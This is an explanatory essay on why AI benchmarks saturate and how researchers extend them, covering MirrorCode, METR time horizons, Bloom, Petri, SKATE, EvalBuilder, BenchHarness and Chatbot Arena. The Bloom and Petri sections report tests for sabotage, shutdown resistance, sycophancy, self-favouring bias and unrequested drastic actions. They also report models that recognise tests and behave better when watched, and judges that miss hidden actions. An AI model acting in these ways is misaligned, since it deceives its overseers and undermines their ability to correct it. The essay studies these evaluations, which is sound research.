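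The benchmark has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. Each comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent solves a task only if its version produces exactly the same output as the original on all of them. An average of 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't pass by storing a list of expected outputs. Epoch AI also scores each solution in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the solution can't call it. When Epoch told agents to try to cheat, none succeeded with the current setup.

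Epoch's public leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, which makes 30 tasks. A model gets three attempts at each task, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. Other experiments had no time limit, and one attempt at a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

In early results reported in The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks (56%), ahead of GPT-5.5 (44%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (32%). Epoch estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. No model solved any of the large tasks. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the best score has probably risen.

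Part of the remaining headroom comes from the strict scoring. Failed rebuilds typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The best versions of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rarely used command for editing dates. That counts as a failure, though Epoch considers it near-perfect. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, a range that spans three doublings. MirrorCode can therefore show that models do some very long tasks, but it can't give an accurate time horizon in hours.

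All of the targets are open-source programs, so their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch checked for signs of memorisation and found that models had rebuilt several programs without showing any, and had failed to rebuild some that they did seem to have memorised. This is good evidence that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, although Epoch can't rule out that it helps. Memorisation might be a bigger problem with larger programs, because very large open-source projects tend to be famous. Epoch has published 22 of the targets and keeps three private.

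MirrorCode also shows how easy it is to set the difficulty too low. Tom Adamczewski, its main engineer, said on an Epoch AI podcast that he had expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before its release. At the time, they had not finished the largest programs, which have about 100,000 lines of code, but his best guess was that they could with a larger budget. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thinks a benchmark can be useful even if models saturate it on the day of release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

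Adamczewski hopes the same setup can extend to the largest software ever written, such as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Going from 16,000 lines to 10 million takes 9.3 doublings. If the work grew in proportion to the number of lines, and models kept doubling the length of work they can do every four months, MirrorCode would stay useful for about three more years.

But the test would become slow and expensive to run. Suppose that attempting a 100,000-line program takes 19 days and costs $2,600. At the same rate, a 10-million-line program would take more than five years and cost $260,000, so the test would stop being useful before one model had finished it. Faster models, or many agents working in parallel, would reduce the time. Even so, a seven-day limit would make the score depend on speed as well as skill.

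Unlike a small program, a larger one requires the agent to plan an overall structure and keep thousands of details consistent over many days. But in MirrorCode the agent always gets exact instructions for what the program should do, however large it is, so the benchmark can't show whether an AI system would choose the right thing to build. Adamczewski describes the question behind MirrorCode as whether AI can do anything in software engineering when the instructions are precise enough.

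### Puzzles with a size setting

Generated puzzles are the easiest tests to make harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Adding a disk roughly doubles that number and takes almost no extra work, because a short program can produce and check a puzzle of any size.

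If a model gets each move right with probability q, and its errors are independent, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is q raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Success with 99.9% accuracy per move | Success with 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | below 0.1% | 4% |

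The number of disks can be raised without limit, and larger puzzles can separate two models that perform equally well on five disks. But the same simple procedure solves every size, so adding disks mostly measures whether a model can follow it for longer without a mistake. A model that is allowed to run code can write a program that solves any size, and then adding disks makes almost no difference.

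Researchers can check whether larger puzzles test anything more than this by using a model's error rate on small puzzles to predict its results on larger ones. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move should solve about 77% of puzzles with eight disks. If it solves only 20%, something else must be going wrong, such as the model losing track of where the disks are.

The number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. They suggested that the model might have seen few examples of the river-crossing puzzle in training. Current models are far stronger, but anyone who set difficulty by solution length alone would face the same problem.

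*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea much more widely. It contains more than 100 generators with adjustable difficulty, covering algebra, logic, graphs and games, and the models tested did much worse on the hard settings than on the easy ones. But its main purpose is training. As with synthetic word problems and GSM8K, a model trained on enough generated puzzles will do well on new ones of the same kind. Raising the difficulty then measures how far the training carries over to larger puzzles.

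### What ten times the length buys

If the time horizon doubles every T months, then making the longest tasks k times as long extends the suite's life by

life gained = T × log₂(k)

Going from 16 hours to 160 makes k equal to 10, which is 3.3 doublings. The result depends heavily on which doubling time one believes:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Life gained |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, in METR's table of January 2026 | 10 months |
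| 4 months | The rate that Newsroom America gives | 13 months |
| 196 days | All models since 2019, in the same METR table | 21 months |

The four-month figure comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 89-day figure predates a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models, so it may be a little too short. All three results depend on METR adding enough tasks throughout the new range, since it would learn very little from a single 160-hour task.

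A test's useful life grows with the logarithm of its tasks' length, but the cost of timing people on those tasks grows at least in proportion to the length. For example, suppose METR wants 20 new tasks and three people to do each. At 16 hours per task, that takes 960 hours of work. At 160 hours per task, it takes 9,600 hours, which is about five years of full-time work for one person and costs $960,000 at $100 an hour. Another tenfold increase in task length would cost $9.6 million and extend the test's life by only another 13 months at the four-month rate.

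More funding can't fully solve this, because a 1,600-hour task takes one person 40 weeks. By the time the first person finished, the horizon of the best models would have doubled twice.

METR staff discussed these difficulties in April 2026, in the comments on the forum post about the "bigger boat". The post had argued that the problem was easy to fix because METR has the money to add more tasks that take between 16 hours and five days. LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that it was working on this, but that long tasks are hard to make and take more than money. His example was MirrorCode, which he said had turned out to be less representative than METR's other tasks and had apparently been partly saturated by models during development. He also agreed that Opus 4.6's true horizon was beyond what the suite could measure accurately.

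Another commenter had asked for someone from METR, perhaps Thomas Kwa, to explain how hard it is to design new tasks. The person who replied, apparently Kwa, said that timing humans on two parts of the suite had taken several researcher-years and was still incomplete. They predicted that the difficulty of making and timing tasks would grow exponentially while the tasks' validity fell, since most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. They also expected that at some point it would no longer be worth keeping the time horizon in its original form.

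The same reply suggested cheaper substitutes, such as having AI judges estimate how long a task would take a person, or using data from ordinary work. Using AI judges would remove the largest cost in the calculation above, but someone would still have to check their estimates against real human times, which are scarcest for the longest tasks. Many of the new measures wouldn't be in human hours, so METR might be able to tell that AI was making research ten times faster without knowing whether a model's horizon had passed 200 hours.

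METR has already moved partly in this direction. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. On 20 November, METR published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

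The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's report on an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. For instance, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For another of the new tasks, METR's researchers grade the work only as above or below a threshold, which doesn't produce a time horizon in hours. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

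## Can AI systems write tests that keep up with them?

Making tests harder takes a lot of human work, so several research groups have tried giving that work to AI models, which may get better at it as they improve. This approach can last only if a model can write or grade useful tests for systems at least as capable as itself, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### How Bloom measures a behaviour

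Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, turns a description of a behaviour into a test of how often an AI model shows it. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present it as much faster than writing such tests by hand.

A researcher writes a configuration file, called a seed, which describes the behaviour, specifies which models will run the test, and can include example transcripts. AI models do the rest in four stages:

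1. Understanding: a model reads the description and examples and writes a more detailed account of the behaviour and how it might arise. The later stages use this account.
2. Scenario writing: a model invents situations that might bring out the behaviour. Each one specifies the setting, the simulated user and the instructions that the tested model will receive.
3. Simulated interaction: a model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the tested model calls. It adapts to the replies and continues until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
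4. Judgement: a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. Another model then writes a report on the whole set.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: delusional sycophancy (such as playing along when a user claims to talk to a pet by telepathy), sabotage on instruction, resistance to being shut down, and bias towards the model's own work when it is supposed to judge neutrally. They ran 300 conversations with each model for each behaviour, 19,200 in all. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Designing and generating the four tests took only a few days.

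Nobody knows how often a model shows such a behaviour, so Bloom's scores cannot be checked against the true rate. Gupta and colleagues instead made ten altered models by giving ordinary Claude models hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering the user or becoming steadily more cheerful. Bloom's scores clearly separated nine of the ten from their unaltered versions. The exception was the model told to promote itself, which did so about as often as the unaltered model.

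The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 model judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the researchers, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

### What Bloom's checks leave open

The altered models were easy to detect, because their hidden instructions contained the same description of the behaviour that Bloom worked from when writing the test. A tendency that a model picks up by accident in training might appear only in situations that nobody thought to describe. The check also compared models with a strong quirk to models that mostly lacked it, which is easier than comparing two frontier models that both misbehave occasionally.

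The correlation of 0.86 comes from only 40 transcripts, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Opus 4.1 was the best of 11 judges on those same transcripts, so its score is probably a little too high. Other judges did much worse. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they refined the judging instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two. The check therefore supports using one judge with one set of instructions, and is only weak evidence about model judges in general.

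Changing the model that writes or runs the scenarios can also change the result. When Gupta and colleagues asked different models to write questions for a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones, Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant.

In another experiment, four models played the user in the same scenarios, which tested for the quirk of growing cheerfulness, and Opus 4.1 judged all the transcripts. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered model scored only about one point higher than the unaltered one on the ten-point scale. With the other three as the user, the difference was about six points.

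Even the amount of reasoning that Bloom's models did could change how the tested models ranked. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by their bias towards their own work and measured how well the rankings from different settings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical). Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied the reasoning effort. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every setting, so Bloom's evidence is fairly solid here for which model did best, but not for the order of the other three.

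### Petri explores where Bloom measures

Researchers using Bloom must know what they are looking for. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, helps them find behaviours they haven't thought of. A researcher supplies a scenario, and an auditor model explores it in conversation with the tested model. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else, or write the beginning of the tested model's reply. Judges then score the transcript for many behaviours at once. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a problem and then Bloom to measure how common it is.

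Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version of Petri with 181 scenarios, 70 of them new. Two auditors run each scenario and three judges score each transcript, which gives 1,086 sets of scores per tested model. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios give a model a chance to misbehave. If twice as many scenarios gave a model a chance to lie, its deception score might double even though the model was the same.

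### Questions that models set each other

Judging behaviour is partly subjective, but a computer can check the answers to many tests of ability. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) uses this automatic checking in a game where models set questions for one another.

Each question is a piece of code whose output the players have to predict. The model that sets the question writes the code and nine wrong answers, and running the code gives the right answer. SKATE rejects the question if the code fails, if there are too few different wrong answers, or if the question is too similar to one that the same model set earlier. All the players then answer it, including the one that set it. They see the right answer mixed with three of the nine wrong ones, and they answer several times with different sets of wrong answers to reduce the effect of luck.

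A game lasts 50 rounds, and each player asks one question per round. A rating system called TrueSkill compares the players two at a time and estimates each one's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. The players can write code about anything from counting letters to chess, unlike a program that generates one kind of puzzle.

A weak model can set a hard question in this game because it doesn't need to know the answer. For example, it can easily write a loop that changes three variables 20 times, and the result is hard to work out without running the code. Claude Haiku 3.5 never wrote a valid question that it could reliably answer itself, but its questions still counted.

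Gould and colleagues tested whether questions written by weaker models can rank stronger ones. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 play the game, then gave the resulting questions to two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The questions distinguished between the two stronger models, and the ranking barely changed when those models joined the game and wrote their own questions.

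This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models that were easy to separate, since Sonnet 4 was far ahead of every other player. It doesn't show that weak models can separate two frontier models of similar ability, or that the method still works when the gap between setter and solver is much wider. A strong enough model might correctly follow any code that a weak one writes. The weak model could write longer code, but that might mostly test how long the strong one can go without making a mistake, as with extra disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

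Gould and colleagues point out that a model allowed to run code can solve every question trivially. Models therefore have to play the game without running code, though they often do so in real programming.

The players may also write questions that favour them. Gould and colleagues looked only at questions that the setter had answered correctly more than 55% of the time. Haiku 3.5 had no such questions. Of the other five models, four did better on their own questions, relative to the other players, than on anyone else's. Some of this advantage comes from the selection, because choosing questions that the setter got right raises the setter's score. If the rest is real, the choice of players affects the results, and four of the six players in the main game were Claude models.

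### Good answerers and good question writers

Tests will improve along with the models that write them only if models that are better at answering questions are also better at writing them. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BenchBench*, using four human-made benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They summarised each benchmark's topics, terms and constraints, and asked six models to write new items from the summaries, with quotas for topic, difficulty and format. Ten models then answered the items. Automatic checks and a model judge removed about 11% of the 16,669 items because they were ambiguous, had the wrong answer marked as correct or were otherwise defective.

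Models' skill at answering tests had a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with their skill at writing them. This estimate is very uncertain because at most eight models took both roles, but it gives little reason to expect that a model that is better at answering tests will always write a better one.

Zheng and colleagues measured the quality of an item by its discrimination, the correlation between answering it correctly and doing well on the other items. Researchers can learn almost nothing about which model is better from an item with a discrimination near zero.

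| Model that wrote the items | Items removed as defective | Average discrimination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

The two columns have a correlation of −0.62, so models that wrote more defective items also tended to write less informative ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their items are faulty. This is plausible, since a wrong answer key penalises good and bad models alike, but most of the correlation comes from GPT-5 mini. Among the other five models, the correlation is only about −0.15.

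### EvalBuilder and cheaper copies of a benchmark

Most of the models in that study were small, and each mainly wrote items on request. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave stronger models much more freedom. In this October 2026 experiment, an AI agent had 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent received seven models' scores on the original benchmark and records of their attempts. It wrote about 50 new tasks and a program to grade them, tried them on the seven models, and revised them as often as it chose.

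Zhu and colleagues then collected new answers from those seven models and from three others that the agent had not been able to test. For every pair of models that the original benchmark could separate, they checked whether the new test ranked the same model higher. Guessing would get about half the pairs right.

| Agent that built the test | Terminal-Bench: all pairs | Terminal-Bench: pairs with an unseen model | SWE-bench: all pairs | SWE-bench: pairs with an unseen model |
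|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 75% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 42% | 62% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62% | 58% | 40% | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 33% | 43% | 32% |

On average, the ten tests got 53% of all model pairs right, and five did worse than guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a substitute for SWE-bench Verified that got 70% of pairs right among the models it had been able to test, but only 14% of pairs that included a new model. Six of the ten also shrank the differences between models to less than half their original size.

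Opus 4.7's 68% result on SWE-bench looks better than it is. The test Opus 4.7 wrote gave all three unseen models the same score, so it couldn't rank them against each other. The 68% came entirely from comparisons between those three models and the seven Opus 4.7 had worked with.

Noise in the original benchmarks accounts for some of the poor results. A pair of models counts the same whether they are 20 points apart or a fraction of a point, and differences of a point or so on SWE-bench Verified are mostly noise. Even a perfect substitute would therefore get some pairs "wrong", but noise alone doesn't easily explain a result as low as 14%.

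A perfect substitute would also be useful for only a limited time. It would save time and money, but it would have the same problems as the original. If the original could no longer rank the best models, the substitute couldn't either.

### BenchHarness and new items from old data

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced BenchHarness, a system that makes harder tests out of existing datasets. The experiments were later updated with GPT-6.1-Sol. A user describes in a few sentences what to test, such as whether a model can follow one speaker when several talk at once. One group of agents divides the request into smaller tasks and searches for datasets that people have already labelled. Other agents turn the data into questions, using tools that can overlap voices or blur images, and then review the questions. After a model takes the test,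 the system can analyse its mistakes and write new questions that target the same weaknesses.

Xiong and colleagues built 16 benchmarks of 200 items each. Human reviewers judged 98.2% of the items correct, a far higher rate than the recent audits of SWE-bench found. However, GPT-6.1-Sol wrote the items and also helped the reviewers check them.

For six of the benchmarks, the researchers could compare scores on the new items and the original data. Models that had scored 80% to 100% on the originals scored 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on the new items, and the gaps between models grew by 2.9 to 27.3 points. So the method can make data useful again after models have come to score high on it. Some of the drop may come from writing items around one model's mistakes, which could also put that model at a disadvantage in comparisons with others.

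However, GPT-6.1-Sol scored between 91.5% and 98.5% on the seven benchmarks that used images and text, with an average of 95.4%. The reviewers had judged 97.6% of those items correct, so a better model had very little room to score higher. GPT-6.1-Sol had access to human labels and web searches while writing the items, which should have allowed it to write questions that it couldn't answer unaided, but it mostly didn't. Nine weaker open models scored between 19% and 92.5%, so the tests were still useful for ranking them.

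### Shared mistakes

SKATE relies on a computer to find the right answer, which few tests can do. Gupta and colleagues recommend Bloom for behaviours such as sycophancy. They advise against using it to decide whether a difficult proof is correct or an agent has finished its task, because the judge may not be capable enough to tell.

Without an independent check, the model that writes a question and the model that answers it can make the same mistake. This seems to have happened in BenchHarness's test of geographic reasoning. The human reviewers found fault with 7 of its 200 items (3.5%), yet GPT-6.1-Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each scored 98.5%, missing only three items. Each must therefore have given the expected answer to at least four of the faulty items. Some of those items may have had minor faults that left the intended answer obvious, but a test whose errors match the models'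 own errors will overestimate their ability.

Models can also share blind spots, as Gould and colleagues acknowledge about the players in SKATE. In BenchBench, models usually had only a modest advantage on items written by models from the same company, but that doesn't rule out weaknesses that all companies' models share.

### Judges weaker than the model they judge

A weaker judge can sometimes grade a stronger model because the judge has more information about the situation. In Bloom's sabotage test, the judge is told which secret task the tested model had to carry out, so it can look for signs of that task. This advantage disappears when a model does something harmful that nobody planned. It also shrinks if the model becomes so good at hiding its actions that the judge can't recognise them in the transcript.

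Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation c, then the average score of k judges has an error variance of

v × (c + (1 − c) / k)

If c is 0.5, three judges reduce the variance by a third, and a thousand would reduce it by no more than half. Petri uses judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which should make c smaller than it would be with three Claude models.

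Bloom's 40 transcripts suggest that c is fairly high within one company. Opus 4.1's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.86, and Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. If the human scores were exactly right and the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the models' scores should correlate with each other at about 0.86 × 0.75, or 0.64. Anthropic reports a correlation of 0.85, so either the two judges shared many of their mistakes or the human scores were noisy.

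### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that a situation is artificial, which makes it look safer than it is. New scenarios don't necessarily prevent this, because they can all look artificial in the same way. In Bloom's four tests, only Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly said they might be in a test.

Those three Claude models also almost never misbehaved in the conversations about delusions and sabotage. They may simply have been well behaved. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 2% for delusional sycophancy without repeatedly mentioning a test. Sonnet 4.5's measured bias towards its own work rose only slightly when Gupta and colleagues removed conversations that were unrealistic or invalid, or in which it seemed aware of the test. Bloom can write unlimited new scenarios, but it can't rank models that all score near zero.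 Gupta and colleagues suggest generating more complex and realistic scenarios as models improve.

Petri 2.0 has two measures to make its scenarios more realistic. A model checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the tested model, and the auditor has to rewrite any message judged implausible. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the scenarios by hand, adding concrete detail and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. On Claude models, the two measures together reduced the rate at which the tested model mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%. The automatic check alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the rewritten scenarios alone by 21.7%.

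This is a large improvement, but it would disappear if newer models were twice as likely to recognise a test. It also covers only recognition that models write down. Anthropic expects the changes to reduce unspoken recognition too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

Making the tests more realistic also led several models to take fewer unrequested drastic actions, apparently because they no longer noticed some of the opportunities. A lower score could therefore mean that the test had become worse at provoking the behaviour.

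### A method that lasts and a scale that doesn't

These tools could stay in use for many years because researchers can replace the models inside them, but each replacement can change what a score means. If researchers using Bloom had switched the simulated user from Opus 4.1 to GPT-5, the altered model's growing cheerfulness would have seemed to almost disappear, even though the model being tested was the same.

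Gupta and colleagues recommend publishing the seed with every Bloom result, so that others can repeat the test with the same settings. This works only while the models named in the seed remain available. If Anthropic withdraws Opus 4.1, nobody will be able to repeat a test that used it, even with the seed.

Researchers can reduce the problem by running the old and new versions on the same models before switching. They should include more than one kind of model, because a new judge might be stricter with one company's style of answer than with another's. They could also keep a few models altered to have known quirks and check that each new version still detects those quirks. SKATE doesn't need a new judge, but its questions change as new players join, so its ratings need similar checks.

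Freezing the scenarios, the simulated user and the judge would make scores much easier to compare across years. But the scenarios would then become less useful over time, like any other fixed benchmark, and the judge would fall further behind the models it grades.

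## Do contests, forecasts and unsolved problems avoid a ceiling?

Some tests draw their difficulty from a rival model, from events that haven't happened yet, or from problems that nobody has solved, so nobody has to set it. Scores on these tests don't reach a ceiling the way MMLU scores did, but each relies on something outside the test that can reach a limit of its own.

### Votes between two answers

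Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, is the best-known system in which people vote between two models' answers to their own requests. It hides the models' names until after the vote and turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In the Elo system, which it used at first, the expected score of model A against model B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings, a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or 64%. The site later switched to the Bradley-Terry model, according to Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. This uses the same kind of curve but estimates all the ratings together.

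Ratings have no maximum, because only the differences between them matter. A model that scores 64% against the current leader is rated 100 points higher, and the next model can do the same against it. Visitors also keep submitting new requests, so nobody has to write test items.

But the gaps shrink if voters can't tell which answer is better. Suppose one model's answer is always better, and voters notice this in a share q of cases and otherwise choose at random. The better model's expected score is then (1 + q)/2, which limits its lead:

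| Share of cases in which voters notice | Expected score | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | unlimited |
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
| 20% | 60% | 70 points |
| 10% | 55% | 35 points |
| 5% | 52.5% | 17 points |

The leader's rating can still rise with each generation, but by smaller and smaller steps, even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* reproduces the leaderboard, where the top two entries score 1502 and 1501, each with a margin of 6. Both are Claude Opus 4.6, one with extended reasoning and one without. A one-point lead means an expected score of 50.1%, and confirming it would take about 460,000 direct votes between them. Extended reasoning may make little difference to everyday requests, or it may help in ways that voters don't see.

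Surge AI, which has an interest in the matter because it sells data labelling, checked 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if voters had chosen at random. The company complains that voters prefer impressive-looking answers to correct ones.

### Choosing which rating to publish

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that a few companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site and published the rating of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

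Every rating depends partly on luck, so the highest of several ratings is too high on average, even if all the versions are identical. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. It got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the ratings of the identical models were within the margin of error. That is correct, since each rating had a margin of about 20 points, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a developer could publish the luckier rating and withhold the other.

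The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent results from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose how much the simulated versions differ, and that the results depend on this choice. It estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in.

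A rough calculation supports LMArena on the question of luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good versions would be about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) above their average by luck.

Real versions differ, though, so a company that tests many of them also finds the one that voters like best. New votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena welcomes it, because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether that's right depends on what voters reward. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the site, and this version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

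Companies with many models on the site also receive more of its visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with a model as the judge, so the gain might be smaller with human voters. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

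LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It planned to label a model's rating as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. The extra votes would correct for lucky scores but not for tuning to voters' tastes. The programmer Simon Willison had complained that the site's first replies ignored selective publication.

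The site is also less suitable for tracking progress over years than a scale with no upper limit suggests. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, though the site had officially retired only 47. Without direct votes between them, old and new models can only be compared through a chain of other models, and errors build up along the chain.

By October 2026 the site, now called Arena, had separate leaderboards for search, web development and AI agents (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). This may help, because a visitor can try out a web page and see whether it works. But few visitors will spend an afternoon checking a proof, so voters' willingness to check answers limits how well the site can rank models on the hardest requests.

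### Games between models

The rules of a game decide who wins, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A game also gets harder as the opponents improve. If all the players improve at the same rate, each will keep winning about half its games. SKATE, in which models set one another coding questions, relies on the same principle.

For the same reason, a win rate doesn't show whether the players have improved. A model rated 1,500 among the models of 2026 could play much better than one rated 1,800 among those of 2024. Organisers can fix this by keeping some old models, or a chess program of known strength, in the pool.

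Games can have a ceiling too. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw. If a share d of games has a winner, and the stronger player wins all of those, its expected score is (1 + d)/2, the same formula as for the voters. When 90% of games are draws, the stronger player can't lead by more than 35 Elo points. Players of a more complex game take longer to reach this ceiling, but they may still reach it.

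A good result in a game is also weak evidence of any other ability. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page reports that the model solves 14% of a set of chess puzzles, while an OpenAI model from October 2025 solves 48%. Yet the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of general capability, at 152 and 151. The chess test uses fixed puzzles, not games between models, but it shows how much chess skill can differ between models of similar general capability. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 is a more extreme example because it could only play chess.

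A loss in a board game can reveal more than a win. A model that loses because it forgets where its pieces are may also have trouble keeping track of details in other long tasks.

Some games are designed to test a more general ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench in July, which tests whether a model gets better at the complex board game Earthborne Rangers by playing it repeatedly, without a rival model. Epoch saw little evidence that models did. Repeated play reveals more about learning from experience than a single win would, but without a rival the game doesn't get harder as models improve.

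A contest between models is only as demanding as its strongest opponent. If one model wins every game, the rating formula gives it an infinite lead, and the organisers learn only that it is better than the rest. They can't test it against a stronger opponent, such as its own successor, until somebody builds one.

### Fresh questions

Regular updates keep LiveBench's newest questions out of models' training data, but they don't make the test harder. Other projects have therefore asked experts for questions that are new and very hard.

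TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 theoretical physics problems with unpublished answers, shows how quickly models can approach the ceiling of a difficult test. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), 35 researchers took part, and each problem would take a leading physicist about a day. In preliminary results in September, the best models solved about 60% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra then scored nearly 90% on the full set, which rose to 49 out of 50 after the team found errors in its answer key. Each correct answer cost less than $3 in computation on average.

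The corrections may have helped Astra slightly, because the team asked it to compare its failed answers with the human ones. This check would have missed any question where Astra and a human made the same mistake. Even at 90%, the test had little room left to measure improvement. The professor who started it does not plan to write another set, because the contributors had already given the hardest well-defined calculations they could think of.

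First Proof tried the same approach in mathematics. Its organisers took 10 lemmas, or intermediate results, from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that an OpenAI model seemed to get five right and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of the six.

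*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the second round, in which, for 7 of 10 problems, at least one of four AI systems produced a proof that passed. Thirty experts refereed 39 proofs, with two or three referees for each, which makes between 78 and 117 referee reports. Each new system would add about 10 proofs to referee.

### Questions about the future

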